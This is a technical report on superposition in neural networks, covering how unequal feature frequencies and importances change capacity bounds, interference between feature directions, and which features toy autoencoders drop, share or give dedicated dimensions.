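# Unequal feature frequencies and unequal feature importance in superposition theory

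## Features, superposition and the assumption that features are alike

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a photograph shows a floppy ear or that a word belongs to a clause describing music. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their account is now a leading explanation of why single neurons in larger networks often respond to several unrelated things.

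A layer has a limited number of dimensions, so the network may give some features their own dimension, make others share, and drop the rest. How the network treats a feature presumably depends on how often the feature occurs and how important it is, but many theoretical results assume that all features are equally frequent and equally important.

### Directions and overlap

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of m numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a vector in m-dimensional space. In the usual picture, every feature has its own direction in that space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present in the input, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. If two directions are at right angles, the value of one feature can be read without the other affecting it. But an m-dimensional space holds at most m directions that are all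 at right angles to one another. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, which causes interference: a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

A neuron is one coordinate axis of the space, and feature directions need not lie along the axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although their directions are still orthogonal. So a feature can have a dedicated dimension (a direction orthogonal to all others) without having a dedicated neuron. Treating each feature as one direction is also a simplification, since some quantities in language models vary along curved surfaces and some concepts span several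 dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues open with an example of five features in two dimensions. Their toy network compresses a vector x of feature values to h = Wx and rebuilds it as x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all five features are active on every input, the trained network gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension and drops the other three. When each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

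Trigonometry gives the interference between features in the pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and a single feature is active with value 1, its own readout is 1. The readouts for its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, are 0.31 although those features are absent, and the readouts for the two far corners are −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well, but it also reduces the true signal, and longer directions compensate for that reduction. The model can therefore represent one active feature with almost no interference.

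When two features 144 degrees apart are active together, the readout mostly loses both, giving each a value of 0.19 instead of 1, and falsely gives the inactive feature between them a value of 0.62.

The arrangement is useful because such collisions are uncommon when features are rare. If five independent features are each active on 20% of inputs, two or more are active together on 26% of inputs. This falls to 8% when each feature is active on 10% of inputs, and to about 2% when each is active on 5%.

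Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case in closed form. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, must fit into one dimension. Storing one and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing them in opposite directions gives an error only when both are active, because they then cancel and the readout misses both, for an expected error of 2p². At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Because the error from sharing scales with p² rather than p, overlap adds little error when features are rarely active. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best purely linear readout of the same code leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however small p is.

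### Frequency and importance

The frequency of feature i, written p_i, is the share of inputs on which it is active; its sparsity is 1 − p_i. Its importance, I_i, is the weight that an error on it carries in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues the loss is the importance-weighted squared error, summed over features and accumulated over inputs:

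L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

A feature's frequency and its importance are separate properties. In a classifier of dog breeds, grass in the background may be one of the most common features but hardly help to tell breeds apart. A floppy ear appears in fewer photographs, but a mistake about it can lead to the wrong breed. In a language model, the feature "this passage is in Basque" is active on a tiny share of text, but a model that misses it will predict badly on nearly every word of that passage.

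The sum of all frequencies is the activation density, E, the expected number of features active at once. Ten thousand features that are each active on 0.5% of inputs give E = 50. So would fifty features that are always active and 9,950 that never are, so E by itself carries no information about inequality. (Elhage and colleagues use "activation density" for a single feature's 1 − S, which is p_i here. Their pentagon experiment with density 0.05 has E = 0.25.)

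If a network drops feature i and outputs zero in its place, the expected loss is the feature's importance I_i times its frequency p_i times the mean square of its strength when active. Frequency and importance affect this loss only through their product, so they can be merged into a single ranking for dropped features. They can't be merged this way for features that share dimensions, as the two-feature example shows once the features differ.

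Suppose feature 1 is the more valuable and already has the dimension. Leaving feature 2 out costs I_2 p_2. Sharing costs (I_1 + I_2) p_1 p_2, since both readings fail when both features are active. Sharing is therefore cheaper exactly when

p_1 < I_2 / (I_1 + I_2)

The frequency of feature 2 cancels out, so the result depends only on how often feature 1 is active and how much an error on it matters relative to an error on feature 2. If the two features are equally important, the threshold for feature 1's frequency is one half. If feature 1 matters 99 times as much, the threshold is one in a hundred. Larger networks have many more possible arrangements, so the formula is not a general rule. It does show that frequency makes sharing less favourable by making collisions more common, whereas importance does so by making each collision more harmful.

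### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

In a toy network, the experimenter sets each feature's frequency p_i and importance I_i. In a trained language model, the features are unknown, so researchers estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the language model's activations. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes an encoder that turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity in the list. Each entry, together with its direction, is called a latent, and the largest SAEs have millions of latents.

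A latent may not match a feature of the network. One feature can be split over several latents, and Michaud and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their working assumption, that each latent belongs to one feature, fails in practice. How often a latent fires is therefore only indirect evidence of how often a feature occurs. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know the true distribution of feature frequencies.

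### Power laws in rank

To model unequal frequencies, theorists usually sort the features from most to least frequent and assume a power law, in which the frequency p_i of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−a). A larger frequency exponent a makes the frequencies more unequal. At a = 0 all features are equally frequent. At a = 1 the tenth feature is a tenth as frequent as the first, and at a = 1.5 it is about a thirtieth as frequent. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law, known as Zipf's law, and distributions with a near 1 are called "Zipf-like". The few most frequent features are called the head, and the many rare ones are called the tail.

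Small changes in the exponent a greatly change how activity is distributed across features. If a million features are equally frequent, any 100 of them account for 0.01% of all activations. At a = 1, the share of the 100 most frequent features is the sum of 1/i up to 100 divided by the same sum up to a million, which is 5.19 / 14.39, or 36%. At a = 1.5 it is 92%. The rarest 900,000 features account for 16% of all activations at a = 1 and less than 0.2% at a = 1.5. Whether a network can ignore its rarest features without losing much therefore depends heavily on a, which is hard to measure.

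A power law also limits E, the average number of features active at once. With a million features and a = 1, the most frequent feature accounts for 1/14.39 of the total frequency. No frequency can exceed 1, so E can be at most about 14. At a = 1.5, the limit is 2.6. In a model with dozens of active features and a steep exponent, the most common features must therefore be less frequent than the power law predicts. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) and *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoid the problem by setting E to 1 by default.

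Papers write the exponent of frequency in different ways, and the same letter can mean different things, so from here on this report calls it a, whatever the source wrote. Liu and colleagues write it as α, as does *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write it as ε_p. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, write it as α + 1, and the items they rank are "quanta", discrete pieces of knowledge or skill that a network learns. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* describes the same model, but it has the excess loss fall as n^(1−α) in the number n of quanta learned, while *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* has it fall as n^(−α). Both mean n^(−(a−1)).

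| Work | Frequency law as written | Value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1/i^α | α |
| *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* | Zipf exponent α | α |
| Michaud and colleagues (2023) | k^(−(α+1)) | α + 1 |
| Michaud and colleagues (2025) | i^(−(1+α)) | 1 + α |
| Guo and colleagues | i^(−ε_p) | ε_p |
| Chen and colleagues | i^(−a) | a |

Importance can follow a power law too. Where a paper ranks features by their total value to the loss, g denotes the exponent. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) calls this exponent β and assumes it is above 1, so that total importance stays finite. (In the SAE paper of Michaud and colleagues (2025), β is instead the rate at which the error on one feature falls as more latents represent it.) Chen and colleagues give frequency and importance separate exponents. Their frequencies fall as i^(−a), and the network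 must reproduce each feature scaled by i^(−b). Squaring the error turns that scale into a weight of i^(−2b), so the total value of a feature falls with exponent g = a + 2b.

### Uniform features, and why theorists like them

Uniform sparsity means that every feature has the same frequency, E divided by the number of features. Uniform importance means that every error carries the same weight, which can be set to 1 because multiplying all the weights by a constant rescales the loss without moving its minimum. Elhage and colleagues use "uniform superposition" for the case where both hold and features also occur independently of one another. A model can have one kind of uniformity without the other. Their first experiments hold sparsity uniform and let importance fall by 30% from each feature to the next, whereas Guo and colleagues hold importance uniform throughout and vary the frequencies only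 in the last part of their study. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) assumes a single sparsity level and an unweighted error. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) makes the strongest assumptions, that exactly one feature is active on each input and that all are equally likely, which give the loss a closed form.

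Assuming that features are alike gives the toy model a symmetry that makes it easier to solve. The network that Elhage and colleagues use to study uniform features has 400 features and 30 dimensions, which means 12,000 entries in W and 400 biases. If the features are interchangeable, swapping the labels of any two does not change the loss, so it is reasonable to look for a solution in which all of them have directions of the same length, the same bias and statistically similar overlaps. This reduces the thousands of unknowns to a few. Guo and colleagues use three: the number of features represented, their common length and their common bias. They replace the individual overlaps with random noise of a single variance. *The Persian Rug* (2024) also solves the toy model through its large-scale symmetries. When features are unequal, each one needs its own length and bias, and its interference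 depends on which others it overlaps with.

A network may not represent all features equally even when they are identical. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 identical features and found that, at small widths, the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one with almost none. A shortage of room is therefore enough to make a network drop features. Because the features are identical, no property of a feature can explain which group it ended up in. When feature frequencies follow a power law with a moderate exponent, the split remains, and more frequent features are more likely to keep a direction.

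## What capacity theorems assume, and what unequal frequencies change

Capacity theorems give the layer width needed to store a given number of features, or to compute with them, while keeping interference below a set tolerance. Some assume only a cap on the number of features active on any one input, so they hold however unequal the feature frequencies are. Others assume that every feature is equally likely to be active, or weight every error equally, and their conclusions can change when features differ in frequency or importance. From here on, d is the number of dimensions (m in the description of the toy network) and N is the number of features.

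### Storing features and reading them back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be to store N features if a separate linear probe must read each one. At most k feature values are nonzero on any input, and all lie between −1 and 1. Every probe must return its feature's value to within ε on every such input. They prove that a width of order k² log N / ε² is enough, and that for a fixed ε a width of order (k² / log k) log(N/k) is necessary. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed.

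The proof that this width is enough uses random directions with entries ±1/√d, each serving as its own probe. The chance that two given directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2), so in a wide enough layer no pair overlaps by more than ε/k. Even if the interference from all k active features has the same sign, it adds up to at most ε. The proof that the width is necessary considers a layer that is too narrow. Any large enough group of features then contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k, and a counting argument from graph theory shows that some probe receives this much interference from each of 2k features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so an input with those k active gives an error above ε.

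These bounds hold for any distribution of inputs that respects the cap of k active features. They require the same error tolerance for every feature, in every combination of k features. The k rarest features of a large layer may never occur together, but the width must still be large enough for that case. The sufficient width is therefore enough for a network with unequal frequencies, though probably more than it needs. The necessary width is not a lower limit for a network that only has to do well on average.

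Nonlinear decoding can greatly reduce the width needed. In classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, a width of order k log(N/k) is enough if an optimisation procedure does the decoding. Garg and colleagues show that the k² dependence remains, up to logarithmic factors, even with a bias and a ReLU on each probe, as long as the probe must classify its feature correctly on every allowed input. Shi and colleagues warn that seemingly conflicting capacity bounds often assume different decoders, value distributions or permitted errors.

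### Computing with features

A network must also compute new features from those it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the AND of every pair of N true-or-false features, with at most s features active at once. Using one neuron per pair would take about N²/2 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are. The average of the neurons that receive both features of a pair approximates the AND of that pair. Other active features disturb some of these neurons, but the error is small because few of them also receive any particular third feature. When the inputs are in superposition, a width of about √N is enough, ignoring logarithms and for a fixed s and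 tolerance. For deep circuits with N gates per layer, the width rises to about N^(2/3) s², with error-correcting layers between the computing layers.

The cap s is again the only condition on how often features occur. Hänni and colleagues present it as an advantage that their features may all be equally important, and say that earlier toy models needed importance to decline from feature to feature. That claim is too strong for the work of Elhage and colleagues, who also trained networks on equally important features.

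Their theorem for deep circuits lets the network fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. If some inputs are much more common than others, that fraction could in principle make up a large share of the inputs the network actually receives. The proof for the error-correcting layers offers some protection, because it bounds the chance of failure for each input separately, over the random choice of weights. Failures should therefore also be rare under any input distribution fixed before the weights are chosen.

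Unequal frequencies matter more for which pairs are worth computing. Take a million independent features with a = 1 and E = 12.5. On an average input, about 78 pairs are active together. Pairs among the 1,000 most frequent features make up only a millionth of all pairs, but they account for 26% of these co-occurrences. A layer that computes every pair equally well uses most of its computation on pairs that are almost never active together.

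Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. Their network must be able to compute any chosen list of N ANDs, so it needs a different parameter setting for each list. There are so many lists that the parameters must hold at least on the order of N log N bits. With square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter, this requires at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons. The bound does not apply to the all-pairs layer, because that layer computes one fixed list and its readout vectors do not count towards its width. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only about √N log N neurons when at most two inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that grows roughly as 2^v.

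The lower bound for networks that never err does not depend on feature frequencies. The version that allows errors requires the network to be right on more than half of the possible inputs, counting each input once. Frequencies would matter if inputs were instead weighted by how often they occur. Suppose that exactly one of a million features is active at a time and the network must map each to its place in a new ordering. If it may be wrong on 10% of occurrences, rather than 10% of the possible inputs, it can ignore the rarest 760,000 features at a = 1, and all but the 58 most common at a = 1.5. The theorem does not rule out such a network, which would do well on a training loss that averages over data.

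Adler and Shavit treat one kind of inequality in detail. They define a feature's influence as the number of outputs that depend on it, and call an input light if it affects at most N^(1/4) outputs and heavy otherwise. For two light inputs, their construction gives each output its own random code and routes both inputs to it. This would cause too much interference for heavy inputs, so each heavy input gets its own reusable code. An output that combines a light and a heavy input needs another method, which includes a gate that detects when two heavy inputs are active together. The construction also reserves separate rows and columns of its matrices for these cases to prevent interference between them. Influence differs from both frequency and importance, but the construction shows that features with unequal roles can call for different codes even when the total width hardly changes. Adler and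 Shavit don't address how to divide capacity between features to minimise a loss, which they regard as a separate optimisation problem.

### A theorem that uses equal probabilities

The proof in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* relies on every feature being active independently with the same probability p. The network resembles the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, but it has no bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, t^q. It has d hidden dimensions and more than d^q features. The theorem bounds how far the network can reduce the expected squared error below that of always outputting zero. Without overlap between features, the best reduction is of order pd, because d features each contribute about p. With overlap, the reduction is at most of order pd^q, and some choice of weights reaches that order when p is below d^(−q). For features this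 rare, overlap reduces the error about as much as increasing the number of dimensions from d to d^q would without overlap.

The upper bound comes from replacing the decoder with the best linear readout of d^q quantities, each a product of q activations. If the frequencies differ, the same argument gives an upper bound equal to the sum of the d^q largest frequencies, times the mean square strength of an active feature. If errors are also weighted, the bound uses the sum of the d^q largest products I_i p_i, the same product that measures the loss from dropping a feature. The paper contains neither calculation, only a remark that its techniques should extend to unequal importance. Neither bound shows whether a network with unequal features comes close to it.

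The same paper gives another bound, which limits the improvement to a constant times d for any pattern of active features, even if some features are far more common than others or tend to occur together. It requires the strengths to follow a suitably concentrated distribution, and it still weights all squared errors equally. The improvement can never exceed E times the mean square strength, so a bound of order d adds little when far fewer than d features are active at once.

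| Result | Condition on inputs | Effect of unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, width for linear readout | At most k active features | None, but the width covers combinations that may never occur |
| Hänni and colleagues, width for all pairwise ANDs | At most s active features | None, but most pairs are very rare |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound without errors | Already holds with two active features | None |
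| Adler and Shavit, lower bound with errors | Every possible input counts equally | Need not hold if errors count by occurrence |
| *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, order pd^q | Independent features with equal p | p d^q becomes a sum over the most frequent features |
| *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, order d | Any pattern of active features | None |

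### The interference between random directions

None of these theorems gives the typical interference in a layer whose features have known, unequal frequencies, but a short calculation does. The calculation and the example that follows are this report's own.

Give each feature a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. Let features be independent and binary, so that x_j is 1 with probability p_j and 0 otherwise. Projecting the activation vector onto feature i's direction gives

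readout_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j g_ij

where g_ij is the overlap between the directions of features i and j. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so the overlap of two random directions has a mean square of 1/d. Its mean is zero, and different overlaps are uncorrelated, so the cross terms vanish on average. What remains is

interference variance = (1/d) Σ_{j≠i} p_j = (E − p_i)/d ≈ E/d

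Average interference depends on the feature frequencies only through their sum, E. Two layers with the same E have the same average interference, even if one has equal frequencies and the other has very unequal ones. A rare feature receives about as much interference as a common one.

The estimate also explains the gap between typical and worst-case results. Overlaps are typically about 1/√d. If k of them have the same sign, they add to k/√d, which is why the guarantee of Garg and colleagues requires d to grow as k². With random signs they mostly cancel, leaving about √(k/d), so d only needs to grow in proportion to k. Hänni and colleagues find the same scaling in their error-correcting layer, whose readout error is of order √(s/d), up to a logarithmic factor.

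### Why rare features are harder to detect

Equal interference doesn't make features equally readable. Suppose d = 512, there are a million features, a = 1 and E = 12.5, which is close to the maximum of about 14 for that exponent. The most frequent feature is active on 87% of inputs, and the rarest on slightly less than one in a million. The interference has a standard deviation of √(12.5/512) = 0.156. Suppose also that a feature is counted as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, halfway between absent and present. If the interference is Gaussian, it exceeds 0.5, or 3.2 standard deviations, on about 7 in 10,000 inputs.

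This false-alarm rate is the same for every feature, but detections are more reliable for features that are active more often. For a feature active on 1% of inputs, about 94% of detections are true. At a frequency of 0.1%, 59% are true, and at one in a million, 0.15% are. On an average input, the million readouts produce about 690 false alarms and 12 or 13 true detections. If all features were equally frequent, these totals would be the same, but just under 2% of detections would be true for every feature.

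If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, reading a feature is better than always reporting it absent only if more than half of its detections are correct. At a threshold of 0.5, about 1,260 features pass this test, and they account for 54% of all activations. No features would pass if all were equally frequent and E stayed the same.

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold for rarer features, which a network can approximate with more negative biases. Under the Gaussian assumption, the threshold that minimises misses plus false alarms is

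t = 1/2 + (E/d) ln((1 − p)/p)

| Frequency | Approximate rank | Detections true at t = 0.5 | Best threshold | Detections true there | Occurrences missed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87 | 94% | 0.61 | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 870 | 59% | 0.67 | 99% | 1.7% |
| 0.000001 | 870,000 | 0.15% | 0.84 | 95% | 15% |

Importance does not change this threshold, because it multiplies the loss from misses and from false alarms on the feature by the same factor. Changing the loss would shift the threshold only if the new loss treated the two errors differently.

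The last row is too optimistic. It uses a Gaussian tail more than five standard deviations out and assumes a fixed variance, but the number of active features varies from input to input. Most false alarms come from inputs with many active features. Allowing for this variation raises the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 7 to about 12 in 10,000. At 0.84, the rate rises from about 4 in 100 million to about one in a million, and slightly fewer than half of the detections are then true. A still higher threshold would make detections reliable again, but the network would miss more of the feature's rare occurrences.

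Extra width reduces both kinds of error. At roughly 1,400 dimensions, a threshold of 0.5 would give about one false alarm per input across all million features, even after allowing for inputs with many active features. The construction of Garg and colleagues, with a cap of 25 active features and an error below 0.5, requires nearly 140,000 dimensions. Most of that difference comes from guaranteeing the error bound for every combination of features.

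### When a dedicated dimension pays

So far, every feature has shared dimensions with other features. A network could instead give some features their own dimensions, orthogonal to everything else, and leave the other features to share the remaining dimensions. The features that still share would then have fewer dimensions but also fewer sources of interference.

Suppose that k features already have dedicated dimensions, and the others have a total frequency of E_k and share d − k dimensions. Their interference variance is V_k = E_k/(d − k). Moving one more feature, with frequency p, to its own dimension changes this to (E_k − p)/(d − k − 1). The new value is lower exactly when

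p > E_k/(d − k) = V_k

Giving a feature its own dimension therefore reduces interference when the feature's frequency exceeds V_k, the interference variance among the features that still share dimensions. V_k is also the average activity per shared dimension, so the rule selects features whose activity is above that average.

With equal frequencies, each feature has p = E/N, and the variance is E/d. In superposition N is larger than d, so p is always smaller than the variance. No feature can therefore get a dedicated dimension by this route, whatever the model's width or sparsity.

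In the example, 46 features qualify, down to a frequency of about 1.9%. They take 9% of the dimensions and remove 31% of the activity from the shared space. The standard deviation of the interference falls from 0.156 to 0.136. False alarms depend on the tail of the interference distribution, so they fall more sharply, from about 7 to 1.2 in 10,000 at a threshold of 0.5. The share of detections that are true rises from 59% to 89% for a feature of frequency 0.001, and from 0.15% to 0.8% for one of frequency one in a million. The number of features worth reading rises from about 1,260 to about 7,100. Most of the benefit goes to the features that still share dimensions, because the common features were the largest sources of their interference.

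The exact choice of 46 matters little in practice. The first ten dedicated dimensions bring nearly four fifths of the reduction in variance, and choosing 40 or 60 instead of 46 makes the result less than half a percent worse. A trained network that followed this logic would gain much from separating the few most frequent features but almost nothing from treating the 46th differently from the 47th.

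Which features qualify depends on the shape of the frequency distribution but not on E, because multiplying all frequencies by the same number multiplies both sides of the rule by that number. Mild inequality is not enough for any feature to qualify. With a million features and 512 dimensions, a must exceed about 0.62 before even the most frequent feature qualifies, and at a = 1.5 about 170 do. For a above 1, the number of qualifying features approaches d(a − 1)/a as the total number of features grows, which at a = 1.5 is a third of the number of dimensions.

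Unequal importance can be added if the loss is the weighted squared interference on all the readouts. Let A be the total importance of the features that share, B their total frequency and D the number of dimensions they share. The loss is then AB/D, and giving a feature with importance I and frequency p its own dimension lowers it when, apart from a small product term,

I/A + p/B > 1/D

A feature's share of total frequency and its share of total importance count equally toward whether it gets its own dimension. A frequent feature qualifies because it often interferes with the others, and an important one because errors in its own readout add more to the loss. In the 512-dimensional example, a feature active on one input in a million would need about 2,000 times the average importance to get its own dimension.

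These results are simplified, because real features vary in strength and are often correlated, and interference need not be Gaussian. The calculation also ignores the bias that a network could use to subtract the average interference from each readout. With that bias, a feature contributes p(1 − p) to the variance instead of p. This lowers the false-alarm rate before any dimensions are dedicated from 7 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, and reduces the number of dedicated dimensions from 46 to 45. The bias matters most for a feature that is almost always active. Such a feature adds nearly constant interference, which the bias removes, so the feature no longer needs its own dimension.

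The assumption that feature directions are random is the largest simplification. In any fixed set of random directions, a feature whose direction happens to overlap strongly with that of a very common feature has a noisier readout than average. A trained network can do better than random directions by arranging which features overlap. It can also use arrangements between giving a feature its own dimension and having it overlap with every other feature. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, for example, two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

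## Small trained networks with unequal features

Gradient descent sets the feature directions in a trained network, and they may not stay random. In small networks, experimenters can choose each feature's frequency and importance, then check which features the network drops, which share dimensions and which get their own. Most of these experiments vary importance and keep frequency equal, and the few that vary frequency are harder to interpret.

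### Importance falls, frequency stays equal

Elhage and colleagues trained the network described earlier, x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), on features that each take a uniformly distributed value between 0 and 1 when active. One set of runs used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with importance 0.7^i for feature i. Another used 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions, with importance 0.9^i. Within a run, all features had the same frequency.

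These larger networks follow the same pattern as the five-feature example. When every feature is always active, they represent only as many features as they have dimensions, as a purely linear network does at any frequency. As frequency falls, the less important features begin to share dimensions, at first in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions), while the most important ones keep their own dimensions. At very low frequencies, even the most important features share.

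Importance falls steeply under the 0.7^i schedule. The twentieth feature has about a thousandth of the importance of the first, and the top five hold 83% of the total. A power law would leave much more of the importance in the tail. Because frequencies are equal, the most important features also have the most total value for reducing the loss, so these runs can't separate the effects of the two.

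The boundary between represented and dropped features can be sharp. Bal (2026) trained the same kind of network in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, with 32 features, 8 dimensions, importance 0.9^i and a frequency of 5%. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important, whose vectors shrank almost to zero. The first dropped feature was about a tenth as important as the top feature, and the dropped features together accounted for about 7% of total importance.

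### Benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues explain these outcomes by splitting the loss into two parts. For a linear network, they adapt an earlier result to get

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum is the feature benefit, which is greatest when every direction has length 1. The second is the interference between overlapping directions. Once a linear network has used all its dimensions, the benefit of an extra feature never makes up for the interference it adds.

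A ReLU changes the second sum. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. If that feature has strength 1, the loss becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

Negative overlaps now cost nothing, which is why antipodal pairs are the first form of sharing to appear.

These formulas assume equal frequencies. This report extends them to unequal frequencies by giving each term in which feature i is the active one a weight of roughly p_i. The benefit of representing feature i is then proportional to I_i p_i, and the interference it causes in the readout of feature j is proportional to I_j p_i, so both grow with feature i's frequency. The interference it receives from feature j is proportional to I_i p_j, which depends on feature j's frequency.

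This is the same difficulty that rare features have with random directions, because interference from common features can add more loss than representing the rare features removes. Training can avoid this by giving a rare feature a direction whose overlap with common features is zero, negative, or small enough for the bias to remove the interference.

### When sharing beats dropping

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to find where one arrangement replaces another. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the frequency the two features shared from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They also calculated the loss from keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both as an antipodal pair.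 The resulting phase diagram has a region for each of these three arrangements, with abrupt boundaries where the loss of one falls below that of another.

Their diagram gives both features the same frequency. This report's own calculation, below, lets the frequencies differ. It assumes that strengths are uniform on [0,1], the two features are independent, the antipodal directions have length 1, and there is no bias.

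If only one feature is active, the antipodal pair makes no error. If both are active, the network reads the difference between their strengths as the value of the stronger feature and reads the weaker one as zero. Either way the error equals the smaller of the two strengths, whose mean square is 1/6. If the network instead drops feature 2, the best it can do is output that feature's mean, p_2/2, which leaves the variance as error. The two losses are

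sharing: p_1 p_2 (I_1 + I_2) / 6

dropping feature 2: I_2 (p_2/3 − p_2²/4)

Sharing is cheaper when

p_1 (1 + I_1/I_2) < 2 − 3p_2/2

When feature 2 is rare, the right-hand side is close to 2, because the feature's own frequency nearly cancels out and the result depends mainly on its partner's frequency. If the partner is active on half of all inputs, sharing gives a lower loss as long as the partner is less than 3 times as important. If the partner is active on 1% of inputs, the limit rises to 199 times. In the earlier example, where features were either 0 or 1, the right-hand side was close to 1 instead of 2. Collisions add less loss when features have graded strengths, because the network loses only the smaller value instead of both.

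When two features are equally frequent, the formula gives the boundaries of the phase diagram. Equally important features should share a dimension when each is active on less than 57% of inputs. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only when each is active on less than 16% of inputs. Above that, the more important feature should have the dimension to itself.

The cancellation determines whether sharing reduces the loss, but the size of the reduction is still proportional to p_2. Storing a feature that is active on one input in a million reduces the loss by at most a third of a millionth of the feature's importance. A small penalty for representing the feature could easily offset that reduction.

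### Which features share

A network with three features and two dimensions can put any two of the features in one dimension and give the third its own. If features i and j share, the pair formula again gives a loss of p_i p_j (I_i + I_j)/6. If all three features are equally important, the loss is lowest when the two rarest share, so the most frequent feature gets its own dimension.

Frequency matters here beyond its contribution to total value. Suppose feature A is active on half of all inputs and has importance 0.1, while B and C are each active on 5% and have importance 1. Frequency times importance is 0.05 for all three. Pairing B with C gives a loss of 0.0008, but pairing A with either of them gives a loss of 0.0046. The common, unimportant feature should get the dedicated dimension because it would often collide with any feature paired with it.

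Elhage and colleagues tested unequal frequencies with five equally important features in two dimensions. They kept four of the features active on 5% of inputs each and varied the frequency of the fifth. At equal frequencies, the feature directions form a regular pentagon. As the fifth feature becomes more frequent, the other directions move away from it, and as it becomes rarer, they move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changes abruptly to one in which the four common features form two antipodal pairs and the fifth is no longer represented.

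Here the rare feature's own frequency clearly matters, unlike in the two-feature calculation. The difference probably comes from the positive overlaps between neighbours in the pentagon, which two antipodal pairs don't have. Keeping the fifth feature therefore adds error whenever one of the other four is active, and the fifth has to be active often enough to offset it. A rare feature that fits into an existing gap adds no such error.

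These networks are hard to train. In this experiment, gradient descent often became stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. A single run could have been misleading about which features the network should drop.

### Capacity and marginal returns

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

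C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature with a dedicated dimension, 1/2 for each member of an equal antipodal pair and 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

The loss is lowest when moving a little capacity from one feature to another brings no gain. All features with a capacity between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same marginal return, meaning the same reduction in loss per extra unit of capacity. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal return is below this common level even at zero capacity. It gets a full dimension if its marginal return stays above that level until its capacity reaches 1.

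Sharing capacity between features also requires diminishing returns. If each further unit of capacity is worth more than the one before, it is best to give some features full capacity and the others none. In the models that Scherlis and colleagues study, returns increase when features are frequent and diminish when they are rare.

They solve one case exactly, in which the network must compute the single number Σ v_i x_i² using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The inputs are independent and identically distributed, so the features differ only in their coefficients v_i. Ignoring a feature increases the loss in proportion to v_i², so a tenfold difference in v_i is a hundredfold difference in importance in the sense used here.

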